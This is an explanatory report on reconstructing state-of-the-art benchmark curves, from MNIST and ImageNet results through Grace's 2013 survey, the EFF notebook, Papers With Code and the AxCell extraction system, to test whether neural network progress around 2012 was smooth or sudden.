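# Reconstructing state-of-the-art curves to test whether neural network progress was smooth or sudden

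## Best-result curves and the question they are meant to answer

A state-of-the-art (SOTA) curve plots the best published result on a fixed test against time. Researchers in artificial intelligence draw such curves to see how fast machines have improved at a task. A few researchers and amateurs have also rebuilt the curves for older tests to find out whether neural networks, the technique behind nearly all of today's AI systems, improved gradually or in leaps. Much of the interest centres on 2012, when a neural network won a well-known image-labelling contest by a wide margin.

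### From a list of results to a curve

A benchmark is a fixed dataset and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare methods. MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, is among the most used. It has 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The usual score is the error rate, the share of test items that a method gets wrong. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) describes a program that misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35%.

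Some benchmarks come with a yearly competition. The most important here is the ImageNet contest, which began in 2010. Its organisers described it in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). They released photographs with labels drawn from 1,000 categories of object, and a second set whose labels they withheld. Teams ran their programs on the second set and submitted the guesses for scoring. A photograph often shows objects other than the one its label names, so the contest used top-5 error, which counts a photograph as correctly classified if the true label is among the program's five guesses.

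Suppose eight groups publish results on an invented benchmark. Some of their methods are neural networks and the others use engineered features, a difference discussed below.

| Year | Method | Kind | Error rate | Best so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | A | engineered features | 20% | 20% |
| 2002 | B | neural network | 25% | 20% |
| 2003 | C | engineered features | 18% | 18% |
| 2004 | D | neural network | 19% | 18% |
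| 2005 | E | engineered features | 16% | 16% |
| 2006 | F | engineered features | 17% | 16% |
| 2007 | G | neural network | 10% | 10% |
| 2009 | H | neural network | 4% | 4% |

The last column gives the values of the SOTA curve. The state-of-the-art result at any date is the best score reported so far, so the curve can stay level or improve but never get worse. When plotted, it looks like a staircase that stays at 20% until 2003, drops to 18%, stays level again, drops to 16% in 2005, and so on. A result that beats every earlier one is a record. After A's opening score, C, E, G and H set records, while B, D and F do not change the curve.

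The people who publish a new method usually also choose the baseline, the earlier method against which they measure their improvement. The inventors of G could truthfully report a gain of six percentage points over E or of seven over F.

To draw a best-result curve, someone first has to gather the results. The largest public archive of results, Papers With Code, ran from 2018 until July 2025, so for benchmarks from the 1990s and 2000s, much of the work is searching old papers.

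### Neural networks and engineered features

A program that labels images has to turn a grid of pixel brightnesses into a word. For a long time, people usually chose what the program should measure and passed the measurements to a fairly simple classifier. Measurements that people design in this way, for images or sound, are called engineered features. The NEC team that won the first ImageNet contest computed two sets of them, one describing the directions of edges in small patches of the image and the other its fine texture. The team recoded the numbers and passed them to a support vector machine, a standard classifier that learns from examples how much weight to give each number.

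A neural network also learns the measurements. It consists of layers of simple arithmetic units joined by adjustable weights. During training, back-propagation calculates how to adjust each weight to make a wrong answer slightly less wrong. A convolutional network, the kind researchers used most for images in this period, applies the same small learned filters across the whole picture, so a filter tuned to a certain stroke responds to it wherever it appears.

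*Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reports results on a dataset covering 3,755 handwritten Chinese characters. Every earlier method used on this dataset had extracted features first, but the paper's network worked from raw pixels. It got 6.5% of the characters wrong, compared with 10.01% for the best earlier method.

Old results can be hard to sort into "neural" and "engineered". In *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) presented feature extractors that were learned rather than designed. But for one of their three benchmarks, a set of images of toys called NORB, they put a layer of fixed, hand-chosen contrast filters in front of the network. That layer reduced the average error from 4.71% to 2.53%, which was enough to beat the previous record of 2.87%.

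Neural networks had a long record on small benchmarks by then. They were among the first classifiers tried on MNIST, in the 1990s. Interest then moved towards elaborate support vector machines, as Cireşan and colleagues recalled in 2010, but work on neural networks continued. A convolutional network reached an error rate of 0.40% in 2003, and another reached 0.39% in 2006, a difference of one misread digit out of 10,000. The error rate then fell to 0.35% in 2010, to 0.27% with a committee of networks, and to 0.23% in February 2012, close to the human rate of roughly 0.2%.

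On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs 32 pixels across in ten categories, Cireşan and colleagues held the best published result in January 2011, an error of 19.51%. The record then fell to 18.50%, and in February 2012 Cireşan and colleagues cut it to 11.21%. This drop of more than seven percentage points in one paper came months before the contest that usually gets credit for the sudden progress in neural networks. Most of the drop came from combining the answers of eight networks, which individually averaged an error of 17.42%.

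The 2012 ImageNet contest made convolutional networks famous, but they already held records. The contest's task was new in scale, with large photographs instead of tiny ones and a thousand categories instead of ten. The winning entry, AlexNet, was a convolutional network with 60 million weights from a team at the University of Toronto. Its top-5 error was 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Russakovsky and colleagues call that year a turning point, and by 2013 the vast majority of entrants were using convolutional networks.

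### Steady improvement or a leap

Two histories fit these facts. Neural networks may have improved at a fairly even pace for many years while other methods held most of the records, then overtaken those methods around 2012. Or they may have improved suddenly. The invented table shows why it is hard to distinguish these histories from a SOTA curve alone.

The neural methods in it scored 25% in 2002, 19% in 2004, 10% in 2007 and 4% in 2009, a steady fall of three points a year. The engineered methods that set records improved by one point a year. The two lines meet at 16% in 2005, and neither changes suddenly. But the staircase barely moves for years and then falls six points in 2007, because B and D, the early neural results, never set records. The fall also looks sharper because no neural results were published between 2004 and 2007. A neural result of 13% in 2006, on the same line, would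 have split the fall into two steps of three points.

There is some reason to take the steady history seriously. The network that set the MNIST record in 2010 used plain layers and ordinary back-propagation. What was new was that Cireşan and colleagues trained it on graphics cards, which ran the training about 40 times faster than a standard processor. They concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". If computing power was the main ingredient and grew at a regular rate, we would roughly expect neural networks to catch up with other methods gradually and then overtake them. This doesn't prove that progress was steady, because results can jump even when computing power grows steadily if a method works only above a certain size.

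### Three things people call a jump

People disagree about 2012 partly because "jump" can mean a large single gain, a gain ahead of the earlier trend, or a lasting change of slope. A result can fit one of these definitions without fitting the others.

A large single gain is a big difference between a new record and the last one, like the six points of method G. How big it looks depends on the scale. A fall in error from 4% to 2% is only two points, but it removes half of the remaining mistakes, as does a fall from 20% to 10%. Some analysts therefore convert an error rate p into its log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. With natural logarithms, the fall from 20% to 10% measures 0.81 and the fall from 4% to 2% measures 0.71, so the two gains are nearly equal even though one is five times as large in points.

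A result is a discontinuity if it arrives ahead of the earlier trend, which is the rate of past improvement. Its size is usually measured in years of progress at that rate, a unit that comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a research group's survey of the history of technologies from bridges to explosives. In the invented table, the record had been falling by one point a year. G lowered it by six points, or six years of progress, just two years after E, so G was a discontinuity of four years. Had G appeared in 2011, it would have been exactly on trend. AI Impacts noted only discontinuities of more than ten years.

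This measure requires extrapolating a past trend, and the choice of trend can affect the result more than anything else. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if we assume that ship size had been growing exponentially. If we instead assume a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster and also fits the earlier ships, the figure drops to 11 or 13 years.

After a lasting change of slope, progress continues at a different rate. The invented record improved by one point a year up to 2005 and by three points a year from then on. Real trends can change slope without a substantial discontinuity. Around the time the first jet-propelled cars appeared, the yearly gain in the land speed record rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour, but AI Impacts found no record more than ten years ahead of a straight line through the whole series. The trend for superconductors, materials that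 carry current without resistance when cold enough, had both a discontinuity and a change of slope. A compound discovered in 1987 was 140 years ahead of the trend in the highest working temperature, and the yearly gain in that temperature rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin.

A large gain is visible on the day of publication. A discontinuity becomes visible once someone has assembled the earlier results. Establishing a change of slope takes years of later results on the same benchmark or a comparable one.

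### Why people ask

Much of the interest in these old curves comes from people who worry about advanced AI. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Grace (2013) wanted to know what to expect once machines reach human-level intelligence and begin to improve their own software. If algorithms have tended to improve in big jumps from single insights, the transition to advanced AI could be abrupt, and a small group with one good idea might get ahead and stay ahead. That is less likely if algorithms have improved by tinkering. The survey found mostly incremental improvement on the scale of years. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* is similarly motivated by the concern that a large discontinuity would make it easier for one party to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

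Ten years after Grace's survey, Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, connected the question of whether progress is smooth or sudden to a dispute over "slow" and "hard" takeoff. The usual reference for that dispute is *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano expects slightly weaker versions of any transformative AI to come first and change the world themselves, so that the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it ever doubles within one year. He still gives the fast alternative about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. His main opponent, Eliezer Yudkowsky, expects little visible change and then a very rapid rise to superhuman ability, taking anywhere from hours to a few years. He compares it to the atomic bomb, because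 no half-working version of the bomb was in use beforehand.

Much practical planning depends on whether takeoff is slow or hard. A slow takeoff would give people time to test weaker systems, learn from their failures and involve governments. In a hard takeoff, safety measures would have to be ready in advance, with no chance of trial and error.

A curve of image-labelling errors may only partly settle such a question. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky responds to historical examples by arguing that progress often looks gradual in hindsight, once people know which quantity to plot, but did not look gradual at the time in anything people cared about. Erdil and Sevilla would have preferred direct data on AI development, but used records partly because such data are hard to get.

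Christiano argues that change is smooth on whatever people are deliberately trying to improve, and can be sudden on everything else. Researchers compete to lower error rates on popular benchmarks, so this is where his view most firmly predicts a smooth curve. A real leap there would probably be stronger evidence against his view than a smooth curve would be against Yudkowsky's.

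## Results compiled by hand: the 2013 survey and the trackers that followed

Testing these views requires having the old results in one place, and for years people gathered them by hand. Grace's 2013 survey, an early and unusually broad attempt, covers six areas: solvers for logic problems, chess and Go programs, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, optimisation problems such as staff scheduling, and machine learning. Grace described it as a collection of first glances at areas where improvement was easy to measure. The machine learning chapter is about ten pages long and consists mostly of previously published charts by other people.

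### The machine learning series

The chapter has results for five kinds of task.

| Task | Where the results came from | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing speech | Historical chart by NIST, the US standards agency | Many separate tests, up to 2009 |
| Parsing sentences | Two research papers and a textbook | Five dates from 1989 to 2008 |
| Translating | NIST evaluation | 2008 and 2009 |
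| Recognising faces | US government evaluations | Three rounds, the last in 2006 |
| Recognising objects | Workshop slides from the PASCAL VOC contest | Four years at most on any one set of photographs |

Most of these series are too short to show whether progress was smooth or sudden. It takes at least three results to see a rate of improvement change, and the translation series has two. NIST compared teams that entered both its 2008 and 2009 evaluations, translating from Arabic or Chinese into English, and most of them scored better in 2009. The speech chart has many more results, but they come from different transcription tasks, so they don't form a single record.

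The parsing list is the only series in the chapter that Grace compiled result by result. A parser works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Researchers designed the first parsers in the 1950s, but Grace found no tests on real text from before 1989. Reported accuracy was 60–77% that year, 90% in 1992, 92.0% in 2005, 90.6% in 2007 and 93.2% in 2008.

These figures don't reliably show a leap followed by a long plateau, because they may not be comparable. The last three come from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who warned that they were "not directly comparable". Russell and Norvig also mentioned a criticism that researchers in the field relied on a few collections of text and might be fitting their programs to the quirks of those texts. The first two figures come from two separate papers, and there is no obvious reason to think they are any more comparable. The apparent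 leap of at least 13 points between 1989 and 1992 could be due to a better method, an easier text or a more lenient scoring rule, and there are no figures for the 13 years after it.

The PASCAL VOC series is much better built. In this yearly contest, programs identified and located objects in photographs. In some years the organisers also ran the new entries on an earlier year's photographs, so a higher score meant a better program rather than an easier test. Grace reprinted the scores on the 2008 and 2009 photographs and noted that progress in locating objects was slow in 2011. However, the series is short, since the slides date from 2011 and 2012.

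The charts do not include the ImageNet contest. It had run three times by 2013, and its 2012 result was already famous, but the survey mentions it only as an anecdote.

### What the survey concluded, and on whose word

Grace concluded overall that improvement was mostly incremental and fairly smooth on the scale of years, based mainly on the longer data series available in areas other than machine learning. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points (the standard rating of playing strength) a year for four decades. Go programs had gained about one stone (a step in the handicap system) a year for three decades. The largest number anyone had factored had grown by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades.

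Grace reported that gains in percentage accuracy in machine learning had diminished steeply over recent decades, though progress on some vision tasks had recently sped up. Much of the support for this comes from experts because few numbers were available.

One of them, the computer scientist Ernest Davis, wrote in a 2012 paper that the best software for most vision and language tasks tends to level off well below human ability, and that further gains are then very hard to get. He gave more detail in an email to Chris Hallquist, who helped collect material for the survey. He wrote that an almost trivial method gets a fairly good score. For instance, a program that matches every pronoun to the most recent candidate is right about 75% or 80% of the time. A medium amount of work then brings a notable improvement, and a great deal of data and tuning brings a little more. After that, returns diminish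 steadily. Davis remembered interviewing a translation researcher whose system scored 0.37 on BLEU, an automatic measure of translation quality, when the competition had 0.35. Davis was unimpressed until a colleague told him how hard it was to gain two points.

Davis's longest comparison was between a 1979 program that extracted facts from news stories with about 40% accuracy and systems 35 years later that scored in the mid-60s. He said the two numbers were not comparable, because the early program was a single graduate student's demonstration.

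Roger Moore, a speech researcher, thought that error rates for transcribing conversation were approaching a floor of 20–50%. In two earlier studies of broadcast news, the error rate had fallen by a fixed amount each time the training data grew by a fixed multiple. Moore had extrapolated from that and estimated that perfect transcription would need between 600,000 and 10 million hours of recorded speech.

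The expectation of slow progress did not hold up. When AI Impacts reproduced the survey's summary in *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017), it added a note that nobody had updated the points since 2013 and that machine learning had generally sped up since then. Davis and Moore may well have been right about the methods that held the records when they wrote, but a plateau in the best methods is weak evidence about the prospects of a rival technique that is still behind and improving.

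Davis allowed for exceptions. "Startling improvements do sometimes occur", he wrote, giving Geoffrey Hinton's success at PASCAL VOC as his example. He almost certainly meant the ImageNet contest, which Hinton's Toronto team had won with AlexNet. The slip is small, but it shows how loosely even a well-informed computer scientist was following the results. Davis said he did not systematically keep track of the numbers.

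The other email came from Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of convolutional networks. He called the ImageNet win the defining moment in recent computer vision. He wrote that the whole field was stunned that the team could get about 15% error when everyone else got 25%, but he described the method as "my good old convolutional net trained with backprop (and a few tricks)". He credited the success to a very efficient program for graphics cards, which let the team train a network in about a week on one machine and then spend eight months experimenting.

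This email is probably the most informative item in the chapter, and it supports both the sudden and the smooth history. The result was a large jump on the contest's own scale, and it surprised specialists in the field. But the method was old, and the main change was how much computation the team could use. LeCun had an obvious stake in presenting the win as a vindication of his own technique, but his account fits the one that Cireşan and colleagues gave of their digit-reading network two years earlier. The surprise is evidence that most vision researchers had not been watching neural networks on comparable tasks, not of how fast the networks had been improving.

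Grace also quotes a Google team that in 2012 reported 15.8% accuracy on a version of ImageNet with 20,000 categories, a 70% relative improvement over the previous best. The previous best was therefore about 9.3%, and the gain was about 6.5 percentage points. LeCun thought the result was already outdated.

### Choosing the problems before or after the progress

Grace acknowledged the risk that people collect results on a problem because progress on it has been remarkable. In the survey, she advises trusting contests more than retrospective comparisons, and problems singled out early more than problems chosen after progress on them had begun.

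The survey's best illustration comes from SAT solvers, programs that try to make a logical formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false. The organisers of the SAT competition run all entrants on the same problems and the same computers. Grace used 190,074 timings from the 2007, 2009 and 2011 contests and summarised the improvement as 5–15% a year. The detailed tables give somewhat higher figures. On 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in two consecutive contests, the best solving time fell by an average of 19% a year.

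João Marques-Silva, a researcher in the field, had compiled another set of timings specifically to illustrate how fast solvers had improved. One of his problems took 1,805 seconds in 1994, 0.11 seconds in 1996 and 0.01 seconds in 2001. The time fell by an average of more than 80% a year over those seven years, but nearly all of the drop came in the first two.

Selection does not explain all of the difference. The two sets cover different years, the field was younger in the 1990s, and it is unclear what computers Marques-Silva used. The timings are also rough. When he later timed historical solvers again, the 1994 solver needed 311 seconds for the same problem instead of 1,805. But several of his problems went from ones no solver could finish within the time limit to ones that took a few seconds or less, and someone illustrating progress would pick problems like these. Choosing problems afterwards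 can therefore exaggerate both how fast and how sudden progress was.

The ImageNet contest passes only half of Grace's test. Its organisers set the task in 2010 without knowing who would do well, but people study it today largely because of what happened there in 2012. A fair sample of image benchmarks would have to include those where nothing dramatic happened that year.

Improvement in the contest data varied enormously between problems. Two years later, some problems took almost as long to solve as before, while others took a tiny fraction of the time. If progress on single problems is this uneven, a smooth average over many of them does not show that progress on any one was smooth. A benchmark such as MNIST averages over 10,000 test items, so its curve could look gradual even if a program learned to read particular kinds of digit all at once.

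Missing results can also look like slow progress. Grace charted programs that draw up staff rosters, using 48 benchmarks and 16 algorithms over nine years, but results were missing for most combinations of benchmark and algorithm. A flat line in that chart generally means that there were only two results and the second was worse. This is hardly better evidence of stagnation than a single result, because someone can always write a program that does badly.

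### Slowing on one scale, speeding up on another

The finding of diminishing gains depends on measuring progress by percentage accuracy. Grace pointed out that progress that is slowing by one measure is always accelerating by some other. For example, if a chess program's speed keeps doubling, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially, while its Elo rating rises roughly linearly.

Suppose an image program's error rate falls from 32% to 20%, then to 10%, then to 4%. Progress seems to be slowing when measured in percentage points, with gains of 12, 10 and 6, but accelerating when measured by the share of remaining errors removed, which rises from 38% to 50% to 60%. Grace thought the second measure was sometimes closer to what people care about, since one more point of accuracy is arguably more useful in a translation program that is 90% accurate than in one that is 30% accurate.

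The choice of scale does not always matter. In the parsing list, where the problem is the numbers themselves, the yearly gain is far smaller after 1992 than before on either measure, and also smaller in log-odds.

### Benenson's tables

The next collections came from people who wanted to know the best current result. Rodrigo Benenson, who created the website *Who is the best at X*, also known as "Are we there yet?", was frustrated by papers that left the best-performing methods out of their comparisons. He invited others to send in results for well-known image benchmarks. Dozens of people contributed, and he checked each entry once.

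His page for image labelling, *Classification datasets results*, has five tables. They contain plenty of results from after 2012 and very few from before.

| Benchmark | Entries | Earliest program result | Program results before 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 50 | 2002 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 categories) | 49 | 2011 | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 categories) | 31 | 2012 | 0 |
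| STL-10 (larger photographs, 10 categories) | 18 | 2011 | 1 |
| SVHN (house numbers from street photographs) | 17 | 2012 | 0 |

For the ImageNet contest, Benenson linked to another site. Only MNIST has enough early results to show an earlier trend, and its table still lacks the 1990s. The table begins with a support vector machine at 0.56% error in 2002. A convolutional network reached 0.40% a year later, but without older results the table can't show whether that was ahead of the trend.

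The gaps distort the CIFAR-10 curve. The two early program results in the table are accuracies of 79.6% and 80%, both from 2011. The table lacks the 19.51% error that Cireşan and colleagues reported in January 2011 and the 18.50% that followed. A curve drawn from it therefore shows the error falling from 20% to 11.21% in 2012, a drop of 8.8 points, when the record actually fell by 7.3. The two missing results make the largest step on the curve about a fifth too large and remove most of the improvement before it.

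The last row of the MNIST table is almost certainly a simple mistake. It lists a 2015 neural network with an error of 14.53%, about ten times worse than anything else there. This doesn't affect a SOTA curve, which tracks only the best score so far. A mistakenly low error would distort the curve, because it would count as a record and hide every genuine record until someone beat it.

### The EFF notebook

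In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, tried to bring these scattered collections together. It wanted to know which kinds of AI it would soon have to deal with in law and policy, and according to its launch announcement there was no good single place to look up the state of the art. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) is a public notebook, a web page that combines text, tables and the code that draws the graphs. It merged data from Benenson's site, Grace's survey, Sarah Constantin's essays on performance trends, and several lists for single fields such as speech recognition.

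They also drew on a collection of AI progress measurements by Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and Miles Brundage, then at Oxford. The notebook's tables generally credit a score to the paper that first reported it, so a reader cannot tell which rows came from Clark and Brundage's collection or how far back that collection went.

The notebook has three levels. A problem is an ability that a machine might learn, such as recognising what is in a picture, and it can include smaller problems. A metric is a way of measuring progress on a problem, usually a benchmark. A measurement is the score of a particular program on a metric at a particular date. Under image classification, for example, CIFAR-10 is a metric, and the 88.79% accuracy that Cireşan and colleagues reached in 2012 is a measurement. Eckersley and Nasser also listed problems that had no metric, hoping that somebody would propose one.

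Part of the collecting was automatic. One script read Benenson's pages, and another extracted scores for Atari video games from tables that people had copied out of papers. Contributors then corrected the imported image data and entered other results by hand. Eckersley and Nasser's import script printed a list of results that it had skipped, including 34 PASCAL VOC scores for locating objects. Eleven of those date from before 2012, compared with three in the notebook's tables for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and SVHN combined. The notebook therefore lacks one of the few image series with a substantial record from before AlexNet.

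Some of the notebook's dates are also imprecise. Of the 20 MNIST results from before 2012, 19 are dated 1 July, apparently a placeholder where only the year was known. Both CIFAR-10 results from 2011 have the same date, so that benchmark has no earlier trend from which to measure a discontinuity. New entries were supposed to use the date when a paper first appeared, but Eckersley and Nasser admitted that they had not checked this carefully for roughly the first hundred. The CIFAR-10 result that Cireşan and colleagues posted in February 2012 is dated 16 June, the date of the conference, which shortens the gap between it and AlexNet's win in October from eight months to four.

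For the ImageNet contest, the notebook lists one leading entry for each year from 2010. This is usually the winner, but the 2014 entry is VGG, which came second with an error of 7.4%. The winning error was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, so the trend before AlexNet consists of a single interval. The table also includes a result of 4.58% from April 2015, labeled "withdrawn". With that row included, the error falls from 7.4% to 3.6% in two steps instead of one.

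Chess is the main exception to the shortage of early data, with ratings that go back to 1984. It also shows why a list of scores can mislead without notes on how they were measured. The best rating on the Swedish list rose 303 points, from 2,935 at the end of 2007 to 3,238 a year later, or about six years of progress at the usual 50 points a year. But Grace had found that the Swedish association switched to faster test computers in 2008, and that the switch alone raised ratings by 120 points on average. Without those points, the jump is less than four years of progress. The only sign of the switch in the notebook is the description of the computer beside each program's name.

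Two of the project's policies limit its use as evidence about neural networks. Contributors were to prioritize results at or near the best of their time. That suits a record of the state of the art, but evidence of steady improvement would lie in early neural results that were far from the best. The notebook also did not track the speed or efficiency of training, though InfoQ's *Electronic Frontier Foundation Measuring Progress of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reported that EFF was inviting outsiders to add such figures. Without them, readers cannot use the notebook to check whether scores rose in step with computing power, as the accounts of LeCun and of Cireşan and colleagues would suggest.

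Stanford's first AI Index appeared the same year and included a section on technical performance. Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) describes the index as an aggregation of diverse data but names no tracker as a source, so it does not establish that the index used EFF's figures.

Eckersley and Nasser hoped a coalition of organisations would take over the notebook. When asked why a dataset was missing, they said there were "a tiny number of us" and invited people to add it themselves. Nobody has updated the notebook since 2017, and EFF keeps it online as an archive. Papers With Code began in 2018.

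## Leaderboard archives and automatic extraction of results

Papers With Code began by copying free public tables that other people had compiled. Its *sota-extractor* program took results from the EFF notebook, a volunteer list of language benchmarks called NLP-progress, and the official pages of a few single benchmarks. By February 2019 the site had more than 500 leaderboards, each a table ranking the results on one benchmark, according to Synced's *Papers With Code Adds State-of-the-Art Features* (2019). Three years later the site's data covered 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language alone.

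### What a row held

Each leaderboard covered one task and one dataset, and each row described one method. The row for Cireşan and colleagues' 2012 CIFAR-10 result would look roughly like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Image classification |
| Dataset | CIFAR-10 |
| Metric | Percentage correct (higher is better) |
| Score | 88.79 |
| Model | Multi-column deep neural network |
| Paper | *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* |
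| Date of paper | February 2012 |
| Extra training data | No |

To draw a SOTA curve from such rows, a user picks one dataset and one metric, sorts the rows by date, and keeps every score that beats all earlier ones. The user must know whether higher or lower scores are better. It may be sensible to leave out methods trained on extra data, because they had an advantage.

The site relied mainly on volunteers to enter and correct results. Its two founders, Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor, helped build a program to assist with this work. In *AxCell* (Kardas, Czapla and colleagues, 2020), they and their co-authors warned that entering results by hand is tedious and leads people to omit some and misreport others. Neither of the site's published data formats has a field for who entered a score or whether anyone checked it against the paper.

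### How errors in the rows change the curve

The date in a row was normally the paper's publication date, though it was optional. Papers with Code's *Evaluation Table Models*, which documents the site's programming interface, has a separate field for the evaluation date, also optional. The difference between the two dates matters most for contests. If a volunteer had taken the winning ImageNet scores of 2010 and 2011 from Russakovsky and colleagues' 2014 paper and used that paper's date, the two error rates, 28.2% and 25.8%, would appear two years after AlexNet's 16.4%. The curve would then start with AlexNet and would not show the drop from 25.8% to 16.4%.

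Inconsistent metrics can do more damage. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, downloaded the site's data and tried to determine whether higher or lower was better for each metric. The answer was clear for 662 metrics, but for another 87, or about one in nine, the data treated higher scores as better on some benchmarks and worse on others, so the researchers had to decide by hand. The interface may have contributed to this, because when someone synchronised an outside table with the site, it treated each metric as a loss, for which lower is better, unless told otherwise.

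The invented benchmark from the beginning of this report shows what happens when a program gets a metric's direction wrong. If the program mistakes the benchmark's error rates for accuracies, it treats method B's 25% in 2002 as the record, and the curve stays flat from then on and leaves out every real record.

Duplicate entries for the same dataset split its history of results between tables. Researchers often refer to a dataset by a long name, a short name or a misspelling, and the site combined tables from several collections that named datasets differently. If volunteers had filed the invented methods C, E and F under a second spelling, the main table would contain only A, B, D, G and H. Method G would then appear to lower the record from 19% to 10%, a fall of nine percentage points instead of six.

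The most serious problem for anyone studying 2012 is that the archive includes old results only if someone chose to enter them. In the data that Ott and colleagues used, the number of benchmarks begins to rise in 2013, which they describe as the start of intense research and continuous progress in image classification. But researchers had been setting records on MNIST since the 1990s, so the date must partly reflect what volunteers chose to enter. Ott and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis that found some bias towards recent work. They judged the archive complete enough for studying many benchmarks together, although their own audit found only about a third of record-setting results in it.

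An archive that starts late can hide a change of slope. The invented record falls by one point a year until 2005 and by three points a year afterwards. If volunteers had entered only the results from 2005 onwards, the records would be 16%, 10% and 4%, two years apart, and progress would look even.

It can also change the apparent size of a single step. Ott and colleagues measured each improvement as a share of the total improvement between the first and last records:

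r = (new record − previous record) / (last record − first record)

Method G accounts for 6 of the 16 points of progress (37.5%) in the full invented history, but 6 of 12 (50%) when the history starts in 2005.

Many of the tables are too short for any such analysis. Only 1,935 of the 3,765 benchmarks had results from at least three different dates.

### Closure, copies and a successor

Facebook completed its purchase of Papers With Code on 11 December 2019 for an undisclosed price, according to the takeover database MergerLinks (2019). Facebook AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* confirms the month. The company, by then called Meta, closed the site on 24 July 2025, according to Coursera.

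The data remained available after the site closed because its developers had always published it. They regenerated the files daily, according to a copy of their documentation at Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. The last files are on GitHub, and Hugging Face keeps a copy from the end of July. Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* has five parts, including about 576,000 paper abstracts and 300,000 links between papers and code. The leaderboard part has only about 2,250 entries, but each is probably a whole task with its datasets and results nested inside.

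These files contain the final state of the tables. The format does not store earlier versions of a row, so a researcher cannot tell when somebody entered a result or what it was before a correction. If a score looks wrong, the researcher can only check it against the paper.

In June 2026 Niels Rogge, who works on open-source software at Hugging Face, launched a successor under the old name. AI agents parse the papers and generate the leaderboards, and Rogge checks the results himself. Rogge (2026) wrote in his announcement that he had so far covered only high-impact papers he already knew to be state of the art. Someone who claimed to have handled the original purchase for Facebook replied that the company had let the community resource "rot".

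Rogge's choice suits a site that helps people find the best current model, but for a history of neural networks it has the same drawback as EFF's preference for leading results. Early neural methods that lost to engineered features would never qualify. Having one person check everything should keep the error rate down, but it limits how far back the site is likely to go.

### How automatic extraction works

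If a program could reliably extract results from papers, the gaps in these archives would take much less work to fill. Researchers have worked on this since at least 2019. AxCell, which Papers With Code used to help its human reviewers, is a good example because its steps are explicit.

AxCell starts from a paper's LaTeX source, the marked-up text used to typeset it. The markup shows where each table begins and how it divides into cells. AxCell first sorts the tables into those with the main results, those that compare variants of the paper's own method, and irrelevant ones, such as lists of settings. It then looks up where the text mentions the content of each cell that isn't a number, and uses those passages to label the cell as a dataset, a metric, the paper's own model, a model from an earlier paper, or something else.

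The next task is to work out what each number measures. A table may say only "acc" above a column, with the name of the dataset in the caption and the task in the introduction. AxCell collects such clues from the number's row and column, the caption, the passages that refer to the table, the abstract and the rest of the paper. It then estimates how likely the number is to belong to each leaderboard k on a fixed list, given the clues e₁, e₂ and so on:

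P(k | clues) ∝ P(k) × P(e₁ | k) × P(e₂ | k) × …

This is a naive Bayes calculation, "naive" because it treats the clues as independent. The fewer datasets or metrics a clue fits, the more it counts. The calculation also allows for a word appearing for some unrelated reason, with a different probability for each part of the paper.

AxCell matched results to a fixed list of 3,445 leaderboards, so a successful match also merged different names for the same dataset. Later systems can work without a list. *A Position Paper on the Automatic Generation of Machine Learning Leaderboards* (Timmer, Wan and Hou, 2025) describes one that starts with an empty database. For each name, it looks for a full or partial match and creates a new entry if it finds none. Partial matching merges separate benchmarks if it is too loose and produces the duplicates described above if it is too strict.

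Finally, AxCell removes doubtful matches and results for earlier models, and keeps only the paper's best score on each leaderboard. Its output lists tasks, datasets, metrics and scores but no dates, so anyone plotting a curve has to take the date from the paper.

Keeping only the best results removes much of what a historian would want. A paper's comparison table often lists methods from many years earlier, including some whose original papers are hard to find. For *MetaLead*, Timmer, Bölücü and Wan (2026) took 43 papers for which an earlier project had recorded 295 best results, and recorded every result given as a number in the main text. They found 3,568 results, including 1,919 for comparison methods. These comparison results can fill gaps in a curve if someone traces each one to its original date.

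### How accurate it is

An extraction system's precision is the share of its extracted results that are correct, and its recall is the share of the papers' results that it extracts. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high.

A result extracted by AxCell, Kardas and colleagues' system, counted as correct only if the task, dataset, metric and score were all right. By that standard, 37.4% of the results it extracted were correct (precision), and it found 23.2% of the results in the papers (recall), for an F1 score of 28.7. On a smaller set of language papers, its F1 score was 25.8, compared with 7.5 for the best earlier system.

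It was more useful as an assistant to volunteers, who could point to a number and choose from five suggested leaderboards instead of searching the whole site. When Kardas and colleagues gave it tables whose cells people had already labelled, its first suggestion was correct for 67% of results in speech recognition and 72% in image segmentation (outlining objects). The correct leaderboard was among its first five suggestions for 81% of speech recognition results and 97% of segmentation results.

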